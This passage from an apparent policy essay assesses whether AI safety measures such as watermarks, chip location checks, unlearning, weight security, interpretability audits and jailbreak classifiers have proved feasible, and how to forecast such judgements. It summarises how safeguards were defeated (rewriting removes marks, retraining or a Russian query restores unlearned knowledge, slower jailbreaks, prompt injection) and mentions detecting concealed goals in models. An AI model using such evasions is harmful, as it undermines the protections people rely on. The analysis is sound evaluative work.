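Dickson also forecast that AI would give major help with verification against serious AI threats only once it was superintelligent, if ever. This bolder forecast has held up less well. AI-assisted hacking is a serious threat, and Claude has already proved that hundreds of entry points are free of the memory errors that hackers often exploit. The forecast still fits threats such as engineered viruses, where the hard part is modelling the human body.

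## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

Some confident claims about the eight measures were too optimistic, and others were too pessimistic. Optimists who were wrong had usually tested a measure too gently, as others soon showed. Pessimists were seldom completely wrong, but their claims often applied only to a harder task than the one at hand or held only for a while.

### Twenty-five claims and their outcomes

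Each claim in the table has one verdict, measured against the standard in the third column.

| Who and when | Claim | Standard implied | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, 2022 | A keyed watermark can identify a model's text without harming quality | Long text that people pass on mostly unedited | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI mark text | Borne out |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023 | Reliable detection of AI text will become impossible | Detection after someone rewrites the text | Rewriting removes marks, but key holders can identify unaltered text | True of a different question |
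| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | No strong watermark is possible | No attacker can remove it without spoiling the text | The proof stands, but the law asks for less | True of a different question |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Detectors of AI text don't work | Accurate enough for teachers | One detector made almost no errors in a 2025 test | Overtaken by events |
| IAPS, 2024 | Timed signals are a feasible way to locate chips | The customer cooperates | Engineers demonstrated it on H100 chips | Borne out |
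| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2026 | Chip tracking is "potentially infeasible" | Companies can build it | Nvidia uses a location tool on over 100,000 chips | Refuted |
| CSET, 2026 | Location checks would give useful leads at a feasible cost | Smugglers get caught more often | No national system exists | Still open |
| Heim and Koessler, 2024 | Developers can measure training compute early | An honest count | EU rules require estimates accurate to within 30% | Borne out |
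| Shavit, 2023 | A body the size of the IAEA could monitor large training runs | Catching a state that cheats | Nobody has a secure way to check training records | Still open |
| Hooker, 2024 | Compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk | Less risk overall | EU enforcement is four months old | Still open |
| Eldan and Russinovich, 2023 | A model can forget Harry Potter | The knowledge is gone | A question in Russian brought it back | Refuted |
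| Center for AI Safety, 2024 | Unlearning removes hazardous knowledge altogether | The knowledge is gone | Brief retraining restored most of it | Refuted |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024 | TAR protects a model against tampering | The attacker can retrain the model | It resisted retraining poorly in others' tests | Refuted |
| Deeb and Roger, 2024 | Filtering training data is "impractical" | Affordable for a new model | Filtering added under 1% to the computation | Refuted |
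| RAND, 2024 | SL5 is "currently not possible" | An online model withstands the most capable states | No company has shown such protection | Borne out |
| Anthropic, 2026 | RAND's verdict on SL5 shows how hard the higher levels are | Anthropic's next level, roughly SL4 | RAND never called SL4 impossible | True of a different question |
| RAND, 2026 | Proven technology is enough for a highly secure data centre | An isolated site withstands the most capable states | RAND has published a design | Still open |
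| Segerie, 2023 | Auditing deception with interpretability is out of reach | Finding a concealed goal | Auditors found a planted one in 2025 | Overtaken by events |
| Amodei, 2025 | Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Most real flaws | The date has not arrived | Still open |
| Nanda, 2025 | Interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI | Near-certainty about superhuman systems | Tests on weaker systems agree | Still open |
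| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 | Defence against universal jailbreaks is tractable | Attackers need more time and skill | Experts need hours instead of minutes | Borne out |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Its third safety level "did prove feasible" | A company can build and run the safeguards | They have been in use since May 2025 | Borne out |
| Common view until 2025 | Proving software correct takes too much labour | Most ordinary software | AI wrote proofs for 123 libraries in weeks | Overtaken by events |
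| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | Guarantees based on a world model are feasible | A limit on harm in the real world | Nobody has built such a system | Still open |
| Dickson, 2024 | Strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach for now | A proof that covers the physical world | None exists | Borne out |

Seven of these claims proved correct and five proved wrong. Three were true but answered a different question, later events made another three irrelevant, and seven are still unresolved.

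Of the 13 claims that something can work, five held up, three failed and five are open. Of the 12 pessimistic claims, two held up, two failed, six were either overtaken or true of a different question, and two are open.

These counts don't show how often feasibility claims come true, because the claims were chosen by judgement from well-known examples and aren't independent. The three failed claims about unlearning, for example, share much the same weakness. Five of the eight optimistic claims with a settled outcome held up, but even in a random sample, that result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

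The verdicts also depend on the third column. Of the five successful optimistic claims, only the one about universal jailbreaks would keep its verdict against a determined opponent, because its standard already includes an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) avoids single verdicts for this sort of reason. Its table of safeguards lists a strength and a weakness for each one. Content filters, for instance, are very effective against misuse but vulnerable to some attacks.

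### Five possible explanations

One explanation is that the impossibility proofs were sound but applied to a stricter standard than policymakers had asked for. This fits watermarking, the only case in which pessimists had proofs, because European law requires less than what the proofs show to be impossible. The stricter standard is still the relevant one for someone worried about organised disinformation. Classifiers are a similar case without a proof, because a filter that experts can break may still delay them for hours.

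Another possibility is that companies call a measure infeasible because they would have to pay for it, then accept it under pressure. Chip tracking fits this explanation best, since Nvidia made its location tool mandatory for foreign cloud companies just before Congress questioned its chief executive. But Nvidia had announced the tool before its trade association expressed any doubts, so the pressure affected only who had to use the tool.

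OpenAI's text watermark fits this pattern less well, because the company already had the watermark and worried mainly about how users would react. Segerie, Dickson and the university researchers behind the watermark proofs had no such costs to avoid. Anthropic, which would have to pay for stronger security for its model weights, doubts that it can reach the higher levels alone, but no law has yet required it to try. Interests can also make claims too optimistic, which is a risk when a company such as Anthropic judges its own safeguards.

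A third explanation is that developers measured early successes without testing against a serious attacker. This closely fits unlearning, and it also fits proof of learning, the 2021 scheme for checking training records, which others broke within months. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problem is common in research on securing language models. They reviewed six areas, including jailbreaks, unlearning and models meant to resist retraining, and found that the original tests of some defences had overstated their robustness.

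Tests against strong attacks are hard to do well. In research on image recognition, the attacker could make only tiny changes to a picture, and software could search for the worst one. Attacks on text have no comparable limit, and people still find stronger ones than software does. An attacker who can retrain a model has even more freedom, because they can search over the model's weights, which are often a thousand times as numerous as the values in an input.

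In the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, only 8% of respondents called unlearning infeasible, though that made it the second most doubted of the 27 measures. Some respondents worried in their comments that people could recover the removed knowledge and that the technique would do little for open models. Later tests supported both concerns.

A stronger attacker would not fix every bad test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines what a defence is allowed to read during scoring. With the attack, prompts, defence and judge unchanged, the defence had a significant benefit in either three of four test conditions or none, depending on which text filled one internal slot.

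Misuse classifiers don't fit this explanation, because Anthropic invited people to attack its prototype before claiming success. Formal verification doesn't either, because the checker rejects invalid proofs no matter who wrote them.

The timing of text watermarks, chip location and compute reporting depended more on adoption than on technique. OpenAI and Anthropic released text watermarks only after European law had begun to require them. Anthropic did so within two weeks, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026).

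Voluntary promises had achieved less. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 to score them on safety promises that most of them had made in 2023. The promise about watermarks covered audio and visual content but not text. The companies averaged 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Some of these companies may protect their weights well but keep the details secret, and others hardly develop models at all.

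In other cases, the timing depended on technical progress. Verifying ordinary software stayed expensive until AI models could write the proofs, and no law passed in 2024 could have made unlearning reliable. Classifiers fall between these two groups. Anthropic's went from a public challenge to a product in three months. More than a year later, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison by FAR.AI, found that some systems resisted the kinds of widely available jailbreaks it tried, while others had many vulnerabilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers of open-weight models still document few technical safeguards.

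The last explanation is that people heard "not now" as "never". It fits weight security, where Anthropic relied on an old RAND judgment of "currently not possible". The old objection to verification also depended on the tools of its time. With watermarks, the confusion was reversed. Sadasivan and colleagues made a prediction about the long run, and many people concluded that marking text was already hopeless. This explanation is the hardest to test because the record rarely shows how readers understood a claim.

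People exaggerate optimistic claims too. When the European marking rule began to cover older systems on 2 December, Gábor (2026) announced in the headline *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek* that trickery with AI was over, but anyone can still remove the mark by rewriting a text thoroughly.

### Cooperative users, opponents and hidden outcomes

Weak testing and slow adoption explain the most, but they explain different cases, because the measures have different jobs.

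Some safety measures only have to work when people cooperate. A watermark can identify text that people pass on unchanged, an honest developer can count its compute, and a willing customer can show where a chip is. The claims in the table that measures can do these things all held up. The remaining work is to get people to use the measures and to make them useful. Ball points out that a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from a mark that only software can read.

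Competition may also weaken cooperation. In July 2026, companies that had signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI discussed clauses under which a provider might deploy a less safe model if competitors did so first. The EU's AI Office replied that companies could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

Other jobs involve an opponent who adapts, such as someone who rewrites marked text, retrains an open-weight model or looks for a jailbreak. In these cases, a claim that the measure "works" means little without an estimate of the resources an attacker would need to defeat it. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but think that protection against the strongest attacks has barely improved.

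The classifier results fit both parts of that view, since experts need much longer than before but still succeed. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, shows a similar trend. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of these attacks that succeed within ten attempts has fallen but remains relatively high.

In a third group of cases, success is hard to observe. Five of the seven open claims concern stolen weights, secret training runs, hidden flaws in models or safety in the physical world. Amodei's claim is also open because its date has not arrived, but a date alone would not settle the others.

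State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model. The forecast will be graded in 2027, but such a theft might never become public, so a year without reports would not show that the forecast was wrong.

### What optimistic and pessimistic errors cost

Most of the optimistic errors were about unlearning, while the pessimistic ones were about watermarks, AI text detectors, chip tracking, data filtering, audits and software verification. Several of the pessimistic claims were correct when they were made. OpenAI's warning to teachers, for example, probably spared some honest students a false accusation.

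Later work contradicted each of the three failed unlearning claims within about a year. Pessimistic claims mostly lasted longer. The one about filtering stood for about a year, those about detectors and audits for about two, and the labour objection to verification for decades, though the trade association's doubt about chip tracking was out of date from the start. Attacking a published method usually takes less work than building a new one. Challenging RMU required only a model and some retraining, whereas testing filtering required training several models from scratch.

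The optimistic errors about unlearning seem to have mainly wasted research time, and no known harm followed from them. The consequences could have been far worse if a developer had released a dangerous open-weight model because unlearning seemed to have made it safe, since nobody could have recalled the copies.

Pessimistic claims can also do permanent damage. A developer who skipped filtering because it seemed impractical can't filter a model's training data after people have downloaded the model. Doubts about chip tracking may have slowed the American bill. If they did, more chips left the country without a required check. But nobody knows how many developers or legislators changed their plans because of these claims, so the amount of harm is uncertain.

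Quick correction also depends on someone being able to see the failure. An overly optimistic claim about weight security could go uncorrected for years, because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

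## How to state, estimate and revise a feasibility judgement

Companies and legislatures have to judge safety measures before anyone knows how they will turn out. They can start from base rates, meaning how often similar claims came true in fields where people have argued about feasibility for decades. They can also check how accurate AI forecasts have been so far. These records are useful for estimating cost and timing, but less useful for judging whether a measure will hold against a determined opponent, which needs a separate estimate.

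### What regulators expected rules to cost

Companies often object to a safety rule because of its cost. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared regulators' cost predictions for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety in the United States, with later studies of their actual costs. The regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

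Estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed show no such bias, at least at the two main federal agencies. They were often accurate, and the wrong ones were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were lower than estimated mainly because the agencies had misjudged how much the rules would achieve. An earlier version of the study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), describes a 1970s standard for coke ovens on which industry spent far less than expected, largely because many plants didn't fully comply, so workers didn't get the protection the rule promised.

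Unexpected inventions also lowered costs. In 1986, nobody could produce the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially, so analysts left it out of their estimates of the cost of phasing out ozone-damaging chemicals. From 1991, most new American cars used it in their air conditioning. Estimates were also too high because of how agencies work. Agencies softened rules at the last minute without updating the estimates, and sometimes deliberately estimated the highest plausible cost in case a company sued. Companies also complained about low estimates, but nobody had much reason to complain about high ones.

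New technology isn't always ready when people expect it to be. Regulators expected new smelting methods to reduce workers' exposure to lead, but the only American smelter using one of them went bankrupt. Companies relied on protective gear instead, and the air in their plants still contained far too much lead several years later.

This record gives some reason to expect that AI safety measures will get cheaper, as Anthropic's classifiers did. But it covers only rules that governments adopted, usually after finding a technology that could meet them. It is also no guide to how robust safety measures will be, because pollution doesn't adapt to get past a filter.

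Forecasts for large public projects tend to err in the opposite direction. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of eight American cities where officials "grossly" overestimated how many people would use new railways and underestimated the cost of building them. An isolated data centre for AI models probably has more in common with a new railway than with a pollution rule, so its planners should expect their cost estimates to be too low.

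### Listening for nuclear tests

A longer dispute was over whether seismic instruments could detect secret underground nuclear tests. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban on explosions above about one kiloton, even if the tester took extreme measures to hide them. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* called a verifiable total ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology could give absolute assurance that nobody had set off a very small bomb.

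Both claims could be true, since one allowed for undetected explosions below a kiloton and the other allowed for none. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* also divides the task into noticing an event, recognising it as an explosion and estimating its size. Under the treaties then in force, which allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons, noticing and recognising explosions was easy. Estimating their size was "remarkably contentious", and the Americans and Soviets were still negotiating over it in the late 1980s.

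van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, followed these negotiations from 1982 to 1990. The main obstacle to tighter limits, according to *The politics of verification*, was that several American administrations did not want to decide whether to stop developing new weapons. This is a judgement about motives, which is harder to check than a claim about seismology, but it fits what happened later.

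By 1999, a presidential directive required the United States to be able to identify evasive nuclear tests of "about a few kilotons", according to the Federation of American Scientists. That October the Senate rejected a treaty banning all tests. The senators' concerns, according to Corden, included doubts about verification and about whether old weapons would stay reliable without testing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* distinguishes monitoring, the technical ability to detect tests, from verification, which is whether that ability is good enough to protect national security. The treaty's supporters argue that any test small enough to escape detection would not affect the military balance. Opponents think such tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage, and better instruments narrow this disagreement without settling it.

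Ploughshares' *Bombers vs. verifiers* reports that the treaty's monitoring network later detected a North Korean test, and quotes an expert who expected the United States to ratify the treaty within a year, which did not happen. The detection was good evidence that the network worked, weaker evidence that it could detect an explosion muffled in a large cavity, and hardly any evidence about how senators would vote.

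Location checks and compute monitoring are the closest parallels in AI, because inspectors are also looking for a large physical activity that is hard to hide. But AI monitoring is harder in two ways. A nuclear test sends waves through the ground whether or not the tester cooperates, whereas a smuggler can keep a chip off the internet. And a kiloton is as destructive today as it was in 1982, but developers need ever less compute to reach a given ability, so a limit on secret training would have to keep falling.

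### When "infeasible" was right

Pessimists have a stronger record on secure government access to encrypted messages. Police and intelligence agencies want to read suspects' messages without making everyone else's less safe. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two agencies each held half of the key to each chip. A year later the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while making the government's key useless. The government gave up the plan within a few years.

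Groups of leading cryptographers warned in 1997 and again in 2015 that any government access to encrypted messages would create weaknesses for criminals and foreign spies to exploit. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several phone companies and copied information that investigators had requested under court orders. The breach involved phone networks, not encrypted messages, but it showed how attractive a point of access is to spies. No government has yet demonstrated a system that gives it access to widely used encrypted messages and reliably keeps others out.

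The cryptographers' claim had features that make a pessimistic claim more believable. They stated the standard for success, which was access for the government and nobody else. They explained how the measure would fail, and the explanation still applied after computers had become thousands of times faster. Many of them also had no product to protect.

In AI, this case bears most directly on a remote kill switch for chips, because anyone who stole the means of using it could shut down other people's computers. It is a weaker argument against location checks, since a chip that reports where it is doesn't have to obey outside commands. It also doesn't show that misuse classifiers are hopeless, because a classifier is useful even if it only delays attackers, whereas a stolen master key can be used immediately.

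### How well people have forecast AI

In 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known outcomes.

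Participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in clean technology. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on four AI tests, and experts had given 24.6%. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but neither individual forecasters nor the median beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

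*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the opposite error in forecasts about AI. In a 2025 trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Forecasters expected 27% of those with AI to complete all three main tasks, but only 5% did, a slightly smaller share than in the internet-only group. Virologists made the worst predictions, although the groups of forecasters were too small for a firm ranking.

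| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |
| Novices with AI who complete the laboratory tasks | 16% | 40% (virologists) | 5% |

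These results suggest asking what kind of progress a safety measure depends on. If a computer can check the work, as with formal proofs, progress may be as fast as on AI tests. If the measure needs new buildings and paying customers, the track record of carbon capture may be a better guide. If it depends on people doing difficult work with AI's help, a model's test scores may be misleading.

*Introducing LEAP* describes a newer monthly survey, which has collected forecasts from more than 300 AI experts since June 2025. In one early round, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. From this and other outcomes, Todd concludes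 that nearly all experts, superforecasters and members of the public had underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd is on the LEAP panel and includes his own wrong forecasts in the assessment.

Forecasters also tend to revise slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that when the panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 again after nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer on a ten-point scale, and the experts' average rose by 0.2. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A new model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

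### Forecasts about safeguards and regulation

These projects have asked mostly about AI's abilities and effects, and seldom about safety measures. One exception is *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4% if companies also kept their models' weights closed and protected the models against jailbreaks, and suppliers of synthetic DNA screened customers and orders.

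The safeguards would thus remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or almost 90%. But the experts had to assume that the safeguards were in place, so their answers help to show how much the safeguards would help, not whether companies would adopt them or how long they would hold. Most participants also expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. A forecast about a safeguard can therefore become outdated because the danger arrives earlier than expected, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

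One survey question is directly relevant to regulation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who had expected this kind of intervention would get no credit for it.

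Even careful forecasters can misinterpret a forecast. The new panel's organisers asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%, which the organisers first reported as the probability of rapid progress. They corrected the report after readers pointed out that someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

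### Splitting the judgement into factors

A forecast of feasibility should therefore begin with a complete claim. For example, someone might claim that by the end of 2029, a leading AI company will run its most capable model only at an isolated site, and that a hired team with $50 million and a year to try will fail to copy the weights. The claim uses a hired team as a substitute for foreign spies because everyone will know whether the team succeeded.

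The claim comes true only if someone builds the site, a company uses it and it holds:

P = P(built) × P(used, given built) × P(holds, given built and used)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, then

P = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.11

Out of 100 imagined futures, someone builds the site in 90. A company uses it in 27 of those 90, and the site holds in about 11 of those 27.

Each probability depends on the ones before it, so the 0.4 applies only to the 27 futures in which a company uses the site. These sites may be stronger than average if companies are more willing to use a design that has survived tests. If the chance of holding were only 0.2 across all 90 designs, using that figure by mistake would give 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.054, half the right answer. The sites could also be weaker than their designers intended if companies agreed to use them only after dropping the most inconvenient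 controls.

The factors also show where effort would do the most good. Doubling the chance that a company uses the site, from 0.3 to 0.6, doubles the result to 0.22, while making the engineering certain to succeed raises the result only to 0.12. Someone who gave the engineering a 0.3 chance and adoption 0.9 would also arrive at 0.11, but would have reason to spend the money on the engineering instead.

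Multiplying many factors together can make almost anything look infeasible. Ten independent steps with an 80% chance each give 0.8^10, or about 11%. People who split a problem very finely tend to forget that the steps often succeed or fail together. They may also overlook other routes to the same goal. An estimate of whether unlearning would work, for example, would have missed data filtering. It is safer to use three or four factors and compare their product with a direct guess about the whole.

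### Changing the estimate when evidence arrives

Suppose that a measure has a 20% chance of success, and then someone builds a working prototype. How much the estimate should rise depends on how much likelier such a prototype is if the measure will succeed than if it will fail. If it is four times likelier, Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 50%

In 100 cases like this, 20 measures will succeed and 80 will fail. If prototypes appear for 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, 16 successes and 16 failures will have prototypes, so half of the measures with a prototype will succeed.

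The ratio of four is hard to estimate, and people usually set it too high because they think only about the successes. In unlearning, methods that later failed had also done well in their developers' tests. If good early results appear for 80% of successes and 60% of failures, the ratio is only 1.33, and the estimate rises from 20% to 25%. A test by independent attackers justifies a higher ratio, because fewer bad measures would pass it.

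New evidence should change only the factors it bears on. When Nvidia released a tool that could report a chip's country, the chance that companies could build location checks rose to nearly 100%, but the chance that the checks would catch a smuggler who stays offline hardly changed. A second demonstration by the same team under the same conditions adds little evidence to the first.

Time passing without a measure arriving is also evidence. Suppose that a measure has a 40% chance of arriving within four years, with the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. After two years without it, the chance that it will arrive by the original date is 1 − √0.6, or about 23%, so a forecaster who still says 40% has in effect become more optimistic.

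### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened:

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 5% to an event that then happened scores 0.95², or about 0.90, while someone who gave it 30% scores 0.70², or 0.49. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.0025 and 0.09.

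A confident "no" therefore earns a small penalty when it is right and a large one when it is wrong. Suppose two forecasters judge ten measures, one giving 5% to each and the other 30%. If one measure succeeds, their total penalties are about 0.93 and 1.30, so the more pessimistic forecaster does better. If two succeed, the totals are about 1.83 and 1.70, and the other forecaster does better. A single outcome can reverse the ranking, so it is weak evidence of which forecaster has better judgement.

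Someone who always says 50% gets an average Brier score of 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports averages of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in October 2025. Scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions, because anybody can get a low average by forecasting things that are nearly certain.

Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by stating the probability they believe. The rule can't score a forecast if nobody will learn the outcome. A company that wants to score its forecasts about protection against spies therefore has to forecast something it can observe, such as the result of a test by a hired team, and accept that the test may differ from a real attack.

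### Expiry dates and triggers for review

An estimate is more likely to stay current if its author decides in advance when to revise it. The simplest method is to set an expiry date. RAND could have written in 2024 that its judgement about the highest security level would lapse after a year, and Anthropic would then have had to look for a newer judgement before citing RAND's in 2026. However, readers may throw out an expired claim that is still true. A mathematical proof doesn't expire, though people may need to check whether its assumptions still fit. Regular reviews also take time, and staff may begin to renew old judgements without thinking.

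AI may make reviews cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals had won clearly in the first half of 2025, but this time they finished only 0.26 points per question ahead, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A funder could have such programs update hundreds of estimates every month and ask people to look at the ones that changed.

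A review can also follow a named event, such as the first public demonstration of an attack or a tenfold fall in cost. This works well only if people can tell whether the event has happened. Anthropic had trouble with this under its 2023 policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It is therefore safer to set a date as well, so that the review happens even if people still disagree about whether the event has occurred.

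### Paid attacks and pilots

A developer can learn more about a measure's robustness by paying people to break it. Participants in such contests found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers that the company's own tests had missed. A contest without a winner is harder to interpret, because the best attackers may have stayed away. A prize of $15,000 may attract hobbyists, but RAND's top class of attacker can spend up to $1 billion on a single target. The result therefore applies to attackers with about the same skill, time and access as the participants. A contest can also produce attacks that others then copy, so the developer has to be able to repair the measure quickly. That isn't possible for a model that people have already downloaded.

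Pilots test whether people will adopt a measure as well as whether it works. The US Environmental Protection Agency planned a vehicle inspection programme for 56 million cars. Harrington and colleagues report that the agency slightly underestimated the cost of repairs and greatly overestimated how much the repairs would reduce pollution. By 1999 only four states had started the programme. A trial with a few thousand cars might have revealed both problems.

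Volunteers in a pilot may be unusually cooperative. A trial of chip location checks among Nvidia's best customers would show little about whether the checks catch smugglers. To test that, the organisers would have to pay someone to hide chips from the inspectors. Companies can also ask for pilots in order to delay a rule they dislike. Delay can help. Industry spent the two years before the American rule on ozone-damaging chemicals looking for alternatives, which probably lowered the cost. But the vehicle programme also started late and still cost more than expected.

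### Disclosing interests

People who make feasibility claims should say what they stand to gain or lose. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, industry estimated that the cuts would cost up to $1,500 per ton. By early 1999, companies could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $150. The comparison isn't exact, because a permit's price reflects the cost of removing the last ton, not the average ton. Still, a tenfold gap is a good reason to ask who made an estimate.

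Disclosing an interest doesn't correct the estimate, though, and readers may use the disclosure as an excuse to ignore a correct claim. The people with the most to lose often know the most about the engineering, and even regulators take most of their cost data from the industries they regulate. Asking an interested party for a probability and a date is more useful. If a trade association gives a measure a 10% chance of working within two years, instead of calling it "potentially infeasible", readers can later check the estimate against what happened.

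### Laws that require what is feasible

The European marking rule and the American chip bill both tie companies' duties to what is feasible, so the duties can grow as technology improves. Pollution laws have done the same for decades by requiring the "best available" technology. The regulator has to identify a method that can meet the standard, and companies may meet it in any way they like, which makes it difficult to argue that compliance is impossible.

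A flexible standard can excuse inaction. A company has little reason to invent a better safeguard if the law will require it to use one. Rivals also benefit if nobody tries, because the best available method stays cheap. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring any company that claims a measure is infeasible to publish what it tried, what it cost and when it will try again. This duty would suit large developers best, because small firms might spend more on paperwork than on safeguards. Lawmakers could also fund research outside the industry.

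### Publicly graded goals

Anthropic's 2026 policy requires the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. Another is to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of dangerous behaviour by staff or models.

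A public goal of this kind can be more ambitious than a promise because the company doesn't have to stop work if it falls short, but this also makes it easy to miss the goal without consequences. Anthropic also chooses the goals and grades itself on them. The policy requires outside experts to review the company's risk reports in some circumstances, and they could grade the roadmap too.

Attaching a probability to each goal would make the grades more informative. Suppose a company gave ten unrelated goals a 50% chance each and met all of them. If its estimates were right, the chance of that would be about 1 in 1,000, so readers could conclude that the goals were easier than the company had said. If it met none, they would have equally good reason to think it had been too optimistic. Some staff would probably object that a published 50% makes a team look uncommitted, and a company worried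 about lawsuits or its share price might refuse to publish probabilities.

### When a published doubt comes true by itself

Publishing a low estimate can drive funders away and so help cause the failure it predicts, in which case the forecast will get an excellent Brier score. Publishing a high estimate is also risky, because companies may release riskier models in the belief that a safeguard will soon be ready.

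Forecasters can reduce the first problem by giving separate estimates for different decisions, for example a 30% chance of success with $100 million of funding and 5% without it. A funder can then compare the benefit of the money with its cost. If success would prevent $1 billion of harm, raising its chance by 25 percentage points is worth $250 million on average, which is more than the cost even though the measure will probably fail. However, only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because if the funder pays, nobody will find out whether the measure would have succeeded without the money.
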